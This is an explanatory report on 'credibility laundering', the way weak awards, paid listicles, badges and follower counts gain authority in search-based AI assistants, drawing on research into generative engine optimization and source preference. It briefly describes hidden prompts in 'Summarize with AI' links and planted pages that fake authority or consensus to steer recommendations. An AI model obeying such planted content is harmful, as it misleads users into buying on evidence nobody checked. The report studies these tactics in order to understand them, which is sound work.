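# Credibility laundering: how weak awards, lists and endorsements gain authority in AI assistants that search

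## What credibility laundering is and how an assistant chooses its sources

Credibility laundering occurs when a doubtful claim gains authority from a sign of approval that involved little or no checking. Suppose the maker of a sleep supplement pays to enter an awards programme that gives a prize to nearly everyone who enters, and a trade site publishes the list of winners. When someone later asks an AI assistant for a good sleep supplement, the assistant searches the web, finds the list and recommends the product as "award-winning". All of this can happen without anyone testing the pills or telling a lie.

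This report is about *retrieval-augmented assistants*, which are AI assistants that fetch documents, usually by web search, and use them to write their answers. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's results work this way at least some of the time. The award in the example is a *curation signal*, a sign that someone has selected or approved a source or a product. People rely on curation signals because many are based on real testing, and that gives others a reason to buy a worthless one that looks the same.

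Laundering differs from misinformation in that it is defined by the route a claim takes, not by whether the claim is false. A laundered claim may be true, since the supplement did win its award and might work, but the reader assumes a check that nobody made. Laundering and misinformation can also overlap. An article in Lawfare uses the related term "narrative laundering" for state-backed propaganda outlets that imitate legitimate media and optimise their pages for search engines.

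Credibility laundering also differs from planting hidden instructions for the model in a page or link. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, a position paper by Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), cites a Microsoft report that companies hid prompts in "Summarize with AI" links to steer assistants towards recommending them. Developers can try to train a model to ignore commands from the web, but an award notice contains no commands. It is ordinary visible text that the assistant ought to take into account, and the defect is in how the organiser gave out the award, not in the page itself.

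### The signals and who issues them

*A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya et al., 2024) defines a credibility signal as any small unit of information used as evidence in judging credibility. It separates signals in the content, such as persuasion techniques, from contextual ones, such as a domain's reputation or the number of shares. Curation signals are mostly contextual. They are supposed to come from someone other than the person making the claim, so it matters who issues them and who pays the issuer.

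Awards come from magazines, trade associations and companies that only run awards, and many of these charge entry fees or sell winners the right to print a logo. Ranked lists come from reviewers who test products, publishers who earn a commission on sales, and sellers. A *listicle* here means an article that ranks the options in a category. Often a company on the list has published the article or paid for it. The marketing agency Seer Interactive describes listicles as a "quick win" for brands that want AI assistants to cite them and want some influence over how competitors are portrayed.

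Marketplaces, certifiers and review platforms issue badges. An online shop may compute a bestseller badge from its sales records, while a certifier may award a badge after inspecting a factory, but the two look much alike on the page. Endorsements come from professional bodies and from individuals, who range from cardiologists to influencers. The name of a journal or newspaper indicates that its editors chose to publish an article, though the same name may also appear on sponsored articles.

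Popularity counts (followers, citations, star ratings) have no issuer in the same sense. A platform counts what its users did, and anyone who can hire users can change the count. Rudzki's *Patterns we see in ChatGPT query fanouts* gives the example of Revolut, a financial company. Two review sites drove how AI assistants described the brand. Revolut scored 4.87 out of 5 on Glassdoor and 1.3 on the smaller Sitejabber, where several reviews looked fake. Rudzki works for Peec AI, which sells software for tracking brands in AI answers and so has a commercial interest in all its figures.

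### Presumed and reputed credibility

Research on how people judge websites provides terms for describing what assistants do with these signals. It goes back to B. J. Fogg and H. Tseng's 1999 paper "The elements of computer credibility", and Mattus (2007) explains the terms in *Finding Credible Information*. In this literature, credibility is the reader's perception of a source, combining trustworthiness (whether the source seems honest and unbiased) with expertise (whether it seems knowledgeable).

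*Presumed credibility* comes from general assumptions about a type of source, such as that a university's website is probably sound. *Reputed credibility* comes from third parties' endorsements, reports or referrals. *Surface credibility* comes from a first look at a site, and *earned credibility* comes from first-hand experience over time. An assistant is poorly placed to judge earned credibility because it hasn't used the products it recommends.

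Fogg's book *Persuasive Technology* gives a domain name ending in .org, which anyone can register, as a web example of presumed credibility, and a site that won an award from *PC Magazine* as an example of reputed credibility. The second example involves both types, because the award only helps if the reader presumes that a magazine of that sort examines what it honours. Reputed credibility therefore depends on the credibility of whoever gave the award, and an assistant that looks no further than the word "award" is presuming that the giver is credible.

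Mattus also relays Fogg and Tseng's distinction between gullibility, which means accepting what isn't credible, and incredulity, which means rejecting what is. Simple distrust is no remedy, because an assistant that ignored every prize and journal name would constantly reject credible sources.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) applied the scheme to large language models, the text-generating systems inside these assistants. They treated the type of source (government agency, newspaper, social media user, private person) as presumed credibility, and newspaper circulation and follower counts as reputed credibility. They measured *source preference*, a model's tendency to favour information or items from some sources when the content is equally good. They gave a model two conflicting tables, first without sources and then with them, and measured how much the probability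 of one answer changed. If a model gives answer A a probability of 0.5 without labels, and 0.7 once A comes from a newspaper and B from a private person, its source preference on that pair is 0.2.

### From the question to the answer

*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) gave an early general description of how these systems work, modelled on Microsoft's BingChat. One model turns the user's question into simpler queries, a search engine returns ranked sources, and further models summarise the sources and write an answer with citations. Current products differ in ways their makers don't fully disclose, and many now search in several rounds, but a curation signal can still enter at the same stages.

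The assistant first decides whether to search, and it seems more likely to do so for shopping questions. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) found that ChatGPT searched for 18 of 23 commercial prompts and 2 of 55 informational ones. The sample is small, and the study comes from Aiso Boost, another AI visibility firm.

Next, the assistant writes its own search queries. In an example on OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a question about good restaurants nearby becomes "top restaurants San Francisco". Google's guide for website owners describes "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related searches at once. In its example, a user asks how to fix a weedy lawn, and one of the searches is "best herbicides for lawns", which requests a ranking the user didn't ask for.

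Rudzki analysed 5 million of these rewritten queries from April 2026, most of them ChatGPT's, and found that "best" was the word ChatGPT added most often. The trade publication PPC Land, reporting the same data, puts "best" at about 15% of affected responses, "reviews" at 7% and "top" at 5%. These words match the titles of listicles and awards pages, so a seller who appears on such a page has an advantage before anyone compares the products. Other assistants handle queries differently. Perplexity mostly shortens the question before searching. Grok restricted searches to named sites in 18.3% of chats, most often Reddit, and it added the product-testing publications Wirecutter and Consumer Reports when users had not mentioned them. A site's reputation can therefore influence Grok's choice of sources before the search engine returns any results.

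Then the search engine ranks pages. Google's AI features use the same core ranking systems as its ordinary search, and those systems take links into account. Since the late 1990s search engines have treated a link as a kind of endorsement of the page it points to, and for almost as long site owners have bought, swapped and mass-produced links to look better endorsed than they are. When assistants began to write answers from search results, Aggarwal and colleagues named the corresponding practice *generative engine optimization* (GEO), which means writing or placing web content so that AI assistants cite it or recommend what it promotes.

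They took the top five Google results for each query, rewrote one chosen at random, and had GPT-3.5 answer from all five. They scored a page's visibility by the share of the answer's words in sentences citing it. One version of the score gave less weight to later sentences. Adding citations, quotations and statistics to a page raised its visibility by up to 40%. Citations and quotations are signs of outside support, but an assistant may reward them even when that support is weak.

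The rewritten page was already among the five, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could have got there unaided. Wen and colleagues make this complaint about academic work on GEO in general. They point out that commercial practitioners need both text that resembles the questions people will ask, so that the search engine retrieves it, and text that changes what the answer says about the product. An awards page can provide both, with a title that resembles "best sleep supplements 2026" and content that gives a reason to recommend the winner.

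Covering many queries may help a page too. Rudzki cites a finding by Metehan Yesilyurt that ChatGPT merges its result lists by reciprocal rank fusion. In the usual form of that method, a page's score is the sum of 1/(60 + rank) over every list it appears on. If ChatGPT does work this way, a listicle that ranks third on three lists, for prices, reviews and alternatives, will score 3/63, or about 0.048, and beat a laboratory report that ranks first on a single list and scores 1/61, or about 0.016. OpenAI says only that it ranks results by multiple factors intended to help users find relevant, reliable information. Google's guide for site owners says that seeking inauthentic "mentions" across the web is less helpful than it might seem, because its systems favour quality and block spam, but the guide includes no measurements to support this.

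Appearing in the search results seems to make an assistant much more likely to mention a brand. In Tannenbaum's data, when neither a brand nor its website appeared in the visible search process, GPT mentioned the brand in 2.8% of answers and Gemini in 3.8%. When the assistant cited the brand's own site without having searched for the brand by name, the rates were 49.0% and 58.4%. These data are observational, so an assistant already likely to recommend a brand may cite its site for that reason. Still, gaps of 40 and 49 percentage points remained across repeated runs of the same prompt.

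The model often has little information when it chooses among search results. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied shopping, hotel and scholarly searches. Each search gave the model up to ten results to choose from, with a title, some content and a web address for each. The address alone can affect the choice, as models selected the same item more often when it was relabelled with a favoured source.

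A search snippet has room for "award-winning" but seldom for the conditions of the award, so it matters whether the assistant opens the page. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small collections of fictional documents and let ten models search them. The first page of results always held one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. When the document supporting the wrong answer came before the one supporting the right answer, rather than after it, nine of the ten models adopted the wrong answer detectably more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, order had a detectable effect on only one of the ten.

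Opening the right document kept some models from giving the wrong answer, but not others. When the wrong document ranked first, Claude Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the right document, but did so in 43% of the other trials. MiniMax M2.5 opened the right document in 181 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them. These documents were only about 17 words long, and the two versions of the task differed in more than the order of evidence, so the numbers won't carry over to the open web. But the findings suggest that anything that moves a page to the top of the search results, including a bought award, can affect the answer through position alone.

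The pages an assistant reads often disagree, so it has to weigh them. Schuster and colleagues found that models generally favored government agencies and newspapers over individuals, but that repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. A manipulator can therefore fake either authority or agreement. A *forged authority* is a page that falsely appears to be backed by an institution, journal or qualified expert. *Synthetic consensus* is a set of pages that seem to agree independently but come from one interested party. Agreement should count only in proportion to *source independence*, the degree to which two sources reached the same claim without copying each other or sharing an origin. If ten blogs repeat the supplement maker's press release, the assistant has one source, and it may not be able to tell this from the blogs' text. Researchers who plant such pages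 usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of test cases in which the assistant recommends what the manipulated pages promote.

Finally, the assistant writes its answer, which can leave out who issued the award, list or endorsement behind it. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) quotes two replies to a question about which phone has the best camera. Google's AI Overview described an Oppo model as "widely rated as the best overall camera phone", without naming the raters, and ChatGPT introduced an iPhone with "my pick right now is", which doesn't mention raters at all.

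The researchers put 117 real shopping questions to each service three times. ChatGPT labelled a product "best" in 73% of the answers that recommended something, Gemini in 43% and AI Overviews in 48%. For 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the service, the label appeared in some of the three answers but not in others. Readers can't tell from the wording whether the label rests on sound testing.

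Citations are the reader's remaining way to check an answer, but there are few of them. Across 55,936 questions, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found an average of 4.3 web addresses per AI answer, far fewer than traditional search engines return. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues caution that citations may also leave out pages the assistant retrieved, and OpenAI advises users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer. *CiteShade* (2026) examines a worse failure, "citation laundering", in which the assistant credits a planted claim to a legitimate source.

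Most people will not open the links, and the answer itself is presumed credible. In *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, Bailey (2025) argues that AI output gains credibility just by appearing inside search engines, email programs and other tools that people already trust. Someone who would have dismissed a trade site's list of winners now gets the same list as advice from the search engine they use every day.

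## What an award or endorsement can prove

An award is evidence of quality only if good products are more likely to win it than bad ones. The *likelihood ratio* is the share of good products that win divided by the share of bad products that win. If the ratio is 1, the award carries no information about quality, and if it is below 1, winning is evidence that the product is bad.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 sleep supplements entered for an award work. The organiser gives prizes to 60% of the supplements that work and 50% of those that don't, which makes 12 winners that work and 40 that don't. A winner has a 12 in 52 chance of working, or about 23%, barely more than the 20% for all entrants. A stricter organiser gives prizes to 30% of the supplements that work and 3% of those that don't. That makes 6 winners that work and, on average, 2.4 that don't, so a winner has about a 71% chance of working.

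The same calculation is quicker in odds. The starting odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio (1.2 for the lax award, 10 for the strict one) gives odds of 0.3 and 2.5, or probabilities of 23% and 71%. Losing is weak evidence in either case. An entrant that fails to win the strict award still has a 15% chance of being good, down from 20%, because most good products don't win it either.

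### When several endorsements agree

If endorsements are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose three reviewers each recommend good supplements three times as often as bad ones, and all three recommend a supplement that had a 20% chance of being good. If each reviewer tested the pills separately, the combined ratio is 27 and the chance rises to about 87%. If two of them copied the third, the ratio is still 3 and the chance rises only to about 43%.

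Many real cases fall in between, for example when reviewers run their own tests but start from the same press kit. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a standard formula for this. If the sources' errors are normally distributed with equal variance and a correlation of ρ, *k* sources are worth k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. For example, three sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5 independent ones.

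Shao and colleagues modeled a source that reaches a yes-or-no verdict, which may be wrong, and sends out three reports, each of which may misstate it. When the reports were right 65% of the time, three that agreed carried as much evidence as 3.0, 1.7, 1.3 or 1.0 independent reports, at correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1 respectively. For reviewers who are right 75% of the time (a ratio of 3, as in the supplement example), the same model gives a chance of about 60% at a correlation of 0.3 and about 50% at 0.6. Counting each source only once is exact for pure copies, but it discards some real evidence when reports are only partly correlated.

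The loss from shared errors can be large. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) reports a finding by Kohli that nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes. By the formula above, a correlation of about 0.44 would have that effect. The finding applies only to the models and tasks that Kohli tested, but it suggests that an assistant can't make up for weak evidence just by asking more models to assess it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) points out that even ten independent reports can all contain the same error.

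### Why an entry fee alone proves nothing

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked when an employer can learn anything from an applicant's education. In the main example, one group of workers produces 1 unit of value and another produces 2. An amount *y* of education costs the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers get no education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, and the more productive ones get *y\** if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, so both conditions hold when *y\** is between 1 and 2. Education then identifies the more productive workers perfectly, even though it doesn't raise productivity, because it costs them less. If it cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

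An entry fee is the same for every entrant, so only the judging can make entering more profitable for good makers than for bad ones. Suppose the fee is $500 and an award adds $2,000 to the winner's profits. If every entrant wins, good and bad makers both gain $1,500, so both enter. If the judges test the pills and pass 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, a good maker expects to gain $1,300 and a bad maker expects to lose $300. Only good makers then have a reason to enter, so the award is strong evidence that a product is good, even though the test is sometimes wrong.

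That changes if winning becomes more valuable, perhaps because AI assistants have begun to repeat the award. If a win is worth $10,000, a bad maker expects to gain $500 from entering, and the ratio drops to 9. A bad maker could also enter ten such programmes and advertise whichever award it wins. If the judges' errors are independent, it has a 65% chance of winning at least one, while a good maker is almost certain to. The ratio for "has won an award" is then only about 1.5. An assistant that finds a win but not the losses should raise its estimate that the maker is good from 20% to 28%.

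Spence adds that a signal can be informative about one ability and not another. A packaging award may be good evidence of design skill but no evidence of the pills' quality. The lack of an award can also mislead. In Spence (1981), *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, talented people who face high costs invest too little in the signal. Likewise, a small company with an excellent supplement may lack the money or staff to enter awards.

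*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compares two seals that websites could buy, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. Their fees were similar, up to $7,999 a year for TRUSTe and $7,000 for BBBOnLine. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own accounts of their practices, while BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in detail. Edelman judged which sites deserved trust by using SiteAdvisor's automated tests for spam, spyware and similar problems. Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

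Among about half a million popular sites, TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the trustworthy ones and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, a ratio of about 0.45, so its seal was a reason to trust a site slightly less. For BBBOnLine the ratio was about 2.4, but only three untrustworthy sites had its seal. Among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the BBBOnLine seal was associated with lower trustworthiness, though the association was not statistically significant. The data support Edelman's criticism of TRUSTe better than the praise of BBBOnLine.

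TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, saying that its seal concerned privacy, that 12% of applicants failed, and that every successful site had to change something first. The point about privacy has some force, since TRUSTe had no rules on spam or software downloads, but a visitor who took the seal as a general sign of honesty would still have been wrong. A 12% failure rate is enough only when bad applicants are rare. In the supplement example, judges who failed 12% of entrants, all of them bad, would remove only 12 of the 80 bad ones, and a winner's chance of being good would still be only 23%.

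### What a paid certifier chooses to reveal

An organiser that depends on fees also has to decide how strict to be. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) analyses a monopoly certifier that learns each product's quality and chooses what to tell buyers. In a broad class of cases, the certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) explains that under such a standard all but the very worst sellers pass, and they pay because buyers would otherwise assume they were among the worst.

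Suppose bottles of a supplement are worth anything from $0 to $100, spread evenly, and buyers pay the average value of what they think they are getting. If all but the worst few bottles are certified, a certified bottle sells for about $50 and an uncertified one for almost nothing. A seller will then pay close to $50 a bottle for a certificate that gives buyers almost no information, so a high fee isn't evidence of strict judging.

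This model fits supplement awards only loosely, because most supplements have no award and buyers don't assume the worst about those that lack one. Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal quality fully. But a certifier benefits from being strict only if buyers know it is strict, and an assistant that calls every product with a prize "award-winning" hides that information.

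Edelman suggests that buyers keep trusting worthless seals, and sellers keep paying for them, because some buyers are naive and others learn slowly. On this account, later members can exploit the reputation a certifier gained from its early, trustworthy members. TRUSTe's history fits this. Judged by their later behaviour, none of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. A language model may be similarly slow to adjust if its training data contain years of praise for an award whose organiser has since lowered the standard.

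A plain pass mark doesn't by itself show that a certifier is lax. Harbaugh and Rasmusen show that even a certifier whose only aim is to inform the public may do best with pass or fail, because applying costs something and middling firms won't pay to have a mediocre score published. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and applying costs 0.4 on the same scale. Only the top fifth of firms apply if the certifier publishes exact scores, but the top half apply if it sets a pass mark at the midpoint, and the average squared error in the public's estimates of quality is then about half as large. Reviewers who don't need a firm's cooperation have less reason to be vague. For example, a magazine that buys its own samples can publish exact scores for products whose makers would never have applied.

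### What the page alone can show

Judging an award therefore takes information about the organiser, which the winner's page seldom provides. In *GroundedGEO*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that whether a claim has support depends on how it relates to evidence outside the page. They call this the *identifiability gap*. Suppose two identical product pages report a successful purity test, but a laboratory has a record of one test and the other never happened. A judge that sees only the question and the page has to give both pages the same score. A more capable model would have the same problem, because its input would still be identical.

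The argument is sound, but it covers only identical pages. If dishonest sellers tend to write differently from honest ones, a judge that sees only text can still do better than chance, at least until the dishonest sellers learn to copy the honest style. A model may also remember relevant facts, such as that the laboratory named on the page doesn't test supplements. That is outside evidence too, though there will be little of it for a new product. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, no AI judge had independent information about whether claims about unknown entities were true. Yet *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changed how much weight models gave to evidence, even when nothing authenticated the source.

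Xia and colleagues' other argument, which they call the *budget asymmetry*, is that a dishonest seller can easily invent any number of specifications and certificates, while an honest one is limited to the facts. They conclude that an assistant that rewards pages for looking well supported will always reward fabrication the most.

"Always" is too strong, because the conclusion assumes that more apparent support keeps earning more reward and that invention has no other drawbacks. If an assistant reads only a short extract, an honest seller may have enough facts to fill it. Lying can also be expensive. Truly Organic, which had altered another firm's organic certificate, settled with the US Federal Trade Commission for $1.7 million. In Xia and colleagues' benchmark, only one of three models clearly favoured unsupported detail. The asymmetry gives sellers a strong incentive to invent, but their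 gain depends on the assistant and the risk of being caught.

Xia and colleagues apply the identifiability gap only to judges that can't look beyond the page. An assistant that can search further may be able to look up a certificate in the issuer's registry. For example, they mention a forged GREENGUARD product certificate that was missing from the registry of UL, the company that runs the scheme.

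A search of this kind is much less useful when the award is real but the judging is weak. The organiser's website will confirm the product page's claim that the supplement won, but the user will still know almost nothing about the pills. To judge the award, the assistant would have to find out how many products entered, how many won and what the judges tested. Even an official registry can't show whether an endorsement is a good sign, because TRUSTe's list of members could be accurate and its seal could still be a bad one.

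Searching further can also turn up more of the seller's own material. Wen and colleagues describe marketing firms that spread posts for a client across outside platforms, chosen because assistants tend to cite them. And extra sources can change what sellers disclose. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, find that when lying carries a penalty, one party's honesty can encourage honesty in others. When parties must instead spend money to publish verifiable evidence, each may publish less because others are informing the reader, and the reader can end up worse off. More pages therefore don't always help, and the most useful are those a seller can't write or commission, such as a regulator's records.

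### When relying on prestige is rational

Few users could test the pills themselves. Prestige often tracks quality, because many editors and certifiers check what they approve and have reputations to lose. It is therefore reasonable to give real weight to an award like the strict one.

Source preference can be sound too. If newspapers are correct in 70% of their disagreements with private people, a model is exactly right to move from 0.5 to 0.7 in favour of the newspaper's answer. An experiment that shows a model favouring a prestigious name doesn't show bias unless we also know how often the source with that name is correct.

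Even repetition can be a useful clue. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* reports that removing duplicate articles made Llama 3.2 much better at resisting copied lies but lowered its acceptance of true claims by 10 percentage points. Certification may also improve products. In Albano and Lizzeri's model (*Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, 2001), a certifier gives sellers more reason to provide quality, though less than they would have if buyers were fully informed.

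How much evidence is enough depends on the stakes. If a good supplement is worth $30 more than its price and a bad one wastes $20, it makes sense to buy when the chance of a good one is above 40%. Only the strict award is enough for that. If a bad supplement could do $200 worth of harm, the chance has to be above 87%, and even the strict award falls short, so the assistant should look for a clinical trial.

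An assistant makes a mistake when it gives an award more weight than the award's likelihood ratio justifies, which for a lax award means almost any weight. It also makes a mistake if it has read the laboratory report that the judges used and still counts the award as new evidence. A weight that was once right can become wrong when sellers start to exploit it. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in both the underlying trait and their ability to game the signal. As the rewards grow, the signal reveals more about gaming ability and less about the trait. Showing the signal to new observers can make it less informative for those who already relied on it. So if assistants start to use awards, the awards may become less useful to human shoppers too.

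It is usually best to give such signals less weight rather than ignore them. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) uses search engines as one example. Suppose a signal would deserve a weight of 1 if nobody gamed it. Once a search engine uses that weight, websites start to game the signal, so the engine re-estimates the weight and eventually settles at, say, 0.7, which the gamed data justify. A slightly lower weight, perhaps 0.6, gives more accurate results. The engine uses the data a little less than it could, but the data improve because websites gain less from gaming the signal. The improved data would justify a weight of about 0.75, but the engine has to stay at 0.6 because raising the weight would encourage more gaming.

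This adjustment isn't needed where Spence's condition holds and better candidates can always get the signal with less money or effort. It also works only for a service large enough to affect what sellers do. A small assistant that discounted awards on its own would just lose information.

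## Experiments that change only the name of the source

To measure how much weight a model gives to a source's name, researchers have to change only the name. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), an influential early study of what persuades models, left out the sources' names. The researchers collected real web pages that disagreed about contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", and recorded which side it took. A paragraph's *win rate* was the share of these contests in which the model sided with it.

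The researchers then edited the paragraphs and compared each edit with a control edit that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective tended to lower the win rate or leave it unchanged. Adding an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, favored relevant text and were mostly unaffected by the signs of care that people look for.

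Aggarwal and colleagues found that citations and quotations make a page more visible in AI answers. Despite the apparent conflict, this finding and that of Wan and colleagues can both be true, because a page can be cited more in an answer without changing its conclusion. Aggarwal and colleagues measured how much of a long answer cited the page, while Wan and colleagues measured which side a yes-or-no answer took.

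Wan and colleagues didn't show the models web addresses or publication dates, so they didn't test whether a model would favor Reuters over an anonymous blog. Later experiments kept the text fixed and changed only the name of the source, which made a large difference.

### Invented agencies and newspapers

Schuster and colleagues began with 373 fictional people, companies, buildings and other entities, and made 7,440 pairs of records that conflict on one detail, such as a date of birth. Because the entities were fictional, there was no right answer for a model to have learned in training. The sources were also fictional. They included government offices such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, newspapers named after imaginary towns, social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505, and private people with ordinary names.

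The 13 models came from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families and ranged from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. All were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. In symbols, the source preference for each pair is

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named),

where A is the answer in the record credited to the first source. The researchers averaged this over all the pairs.

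Many models favour either the first table or the second, regardless of what it contains, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders. Suppose that when neither table has a source, a model gives the first table's answer a probability of 0.8 and the second's 0.2. If naming a newspaper raises the probability of the newspaper's answer from 0.8 to 0.9 when its table comes first, and from 0.2 to 0.4 when it comes second, the source preference is the average of the two increases, 0.1 and 0.2, which is 0.15.

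All 13 models favoured a record with a named source over one marked "No source available". Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual, and the combined ranking put government first, newspapers second and individuals last. Rewording the prompt did not change this order, and neither did adding a third option, "Can't be answered". Most models seldom chose that option, although it was arguably the correct reply.

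Every model also tended to side with the more popular source. The researchers gave some newspapers a circulation of 100 to 5,000 and others 25,000 to 600,000, and they gave social media users either fewer than 100 followers or at least 1,000. When they presented the newspapers' numbers as article IDs instead of circulation, the preference disappeared, so the models were responding to popularity and not just to a large number. Academic titles had only a weak effect in this experiment, though the same may not be true of prestige markers on scholarly papers.

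The circulation figures appeared only in the prompt, and the models could not check them. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) found a similar response to unverified claims of accuracy. It credited wrong answers to a source described as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. A Gemma model adopted the wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the stated accuracy was 20%, and 58.6% of the time when it was 90%. For a Claude model the rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, and for a GPT model it barely changed. Believing a source that is described as 90% accurate is reasonable if the figure is true, but an assistant that searches may get the figure from the page that benefits from it.

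### Copies and second witnesses

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether the preference for government sources held when several weaker sources disagreed. They paired one government record with a conflicting claim from social media users, presented in three ways. In the first, two users each had their own copy of the table. In the second, a single table named both users in its heading. In the third, one user's table appeared twice.

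Two tables from two users shifted the average preference by 33.9 percentage points toward social media, enough to make every model prefer it to the government. Naming both users above a single table shifted it by only 6.2 points, and the models still preferred the government. Repeating one user's table shifted it by 30.0 points, almost as much as adding a second user with a separate table.

Adding a second user had a small effect, and adding a copy had a large one. This is close to the opposite of how evidence should add up, since a copy can't strengthen a claim the way a second witness can. The small response to the second user isn't clearly a mistake, because a heading with two names doesn't show whether the two people checked separately. The large response to a copy is a mistake either way, and it favours anyone who can publish the same text many times.

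Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore "simple repetition" helped, but for most of them it didn't restore the original ranking. The researchers had more success with training. They made a copy of the small model Gemma 3 4B, the student, and trained it to imitate the original, the teacher. The training minimised

0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition),

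where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The second term teaches the student to answer as if it had seen each table once. The first keeps its other answers from drifting.

The trained model also received a prompt to consider credibility. In contests between a government record and an unattributed one, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the model kept about 72.5% of its original preference for government. The training examples featured only newspapers and private people, so the improvement carried over to types of source that weren't in the training data. But the experiment tested only one small model on exact copies of tables, which a simple filter could have removed. Copies on the web are often paraphrased, and the experiment doesn't show that the training would help with those.

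### Real outlets, journals and shops

Experiments with invented names show how models treat a type of source, but models also learn the reputations of real sources in training. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models with the names of news outlets, academic venues and online shops. In the *direct* test, they asked a model which of two sources it preferred. In the *indirect* test, they showed it two items with the same meaning, such as two versions of one news story, under different source names and asked which was better by a given standard. They then calculated the share of its pairings that each source won.

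Larger models generally had stronger preferences than smaller ones, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the sources similarly. The rankings also depended on the subject. When models recommended readings for a seminar, they chose a health paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) 96% of the time, but a computer vision paper with the same label only 19% of the time. They chose Best Buy, an electronics retailer, in 97% of its comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries.

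A sensible reader would also use a name this way, since a medical journal's editors are poor judges of computer vision. Other rankings made less sense. The general science journal *PNAS* ranked highly in every field, and *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, ranked above a machine translation conference for papers on computational linguistics.

The two papers had the same content, so the journal's name was almost the only basis for choosing between them. The 96% figure therefore doesn't mean that NEJM's name would outweigh a better paper from another journal. Similarly, if someone asks which of two identical stories meets higher journalistic standards, picking the one from the more careful outlet is reasonable. Khan and colleagues came closer to testing a conflict between name and content. They used stories about 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that places left-leaning, centrist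 and right-leaning coverage side by side, so the articles differed in content. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices shifted noticeably, and right-leaning stories did better under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets.

They also replaced the names with credentials to see whether models would favour the stronger ones. The models consistently favoured venues with a higher h5-index, which is the largest number *h* such that *h* of a venue's papers from the past five years have at least *h* citations each. Some models favoured outlets with more followers, while others favoured those with fewer. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour outlets with fewer followers when asked directly but those with more when choosing between stories. Models also reacted differently when given an outlet's founding date instead of its age in years, although both give the same information.

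Schuster and colleagues found that follower counts had a much more consistent effect. They compared accounts with almost no followers to accounts with at least 1,000, whereas Khan and colleagues used the credentials of established outlets, which may explain the difference. A seller who buys followers can't be sure how they will affect any particular model, but going from almost none to thousands looks like the safer purchase.

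A model can also favor a source less when it sees the source's web handle instead of its full name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons that used its name, but in 53% of those that used its X handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues point out that an impersonator might also gain trust by using a handle that looks like a respected name.

The origin of these reputations is unclear. Khan and colleagues counted how often each outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text, but the counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News ranked low despite having higher counts than CNN and the BBC, which ranked high. Finding where a model stores an outlet's reputation requires measurements inside the model.

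### Preferences in live search

Song and colleagues let 12 models search the live web for 4,822 requests, of which 1,500 were for products, 786 for hotels and 2,536 for academic papers. Unlike identical texts, live results can differ in more than the name of the source, so if a model picks Walmart's listings more often than eBay's, the reason may be that Walmart had better listings or higher places in the results.

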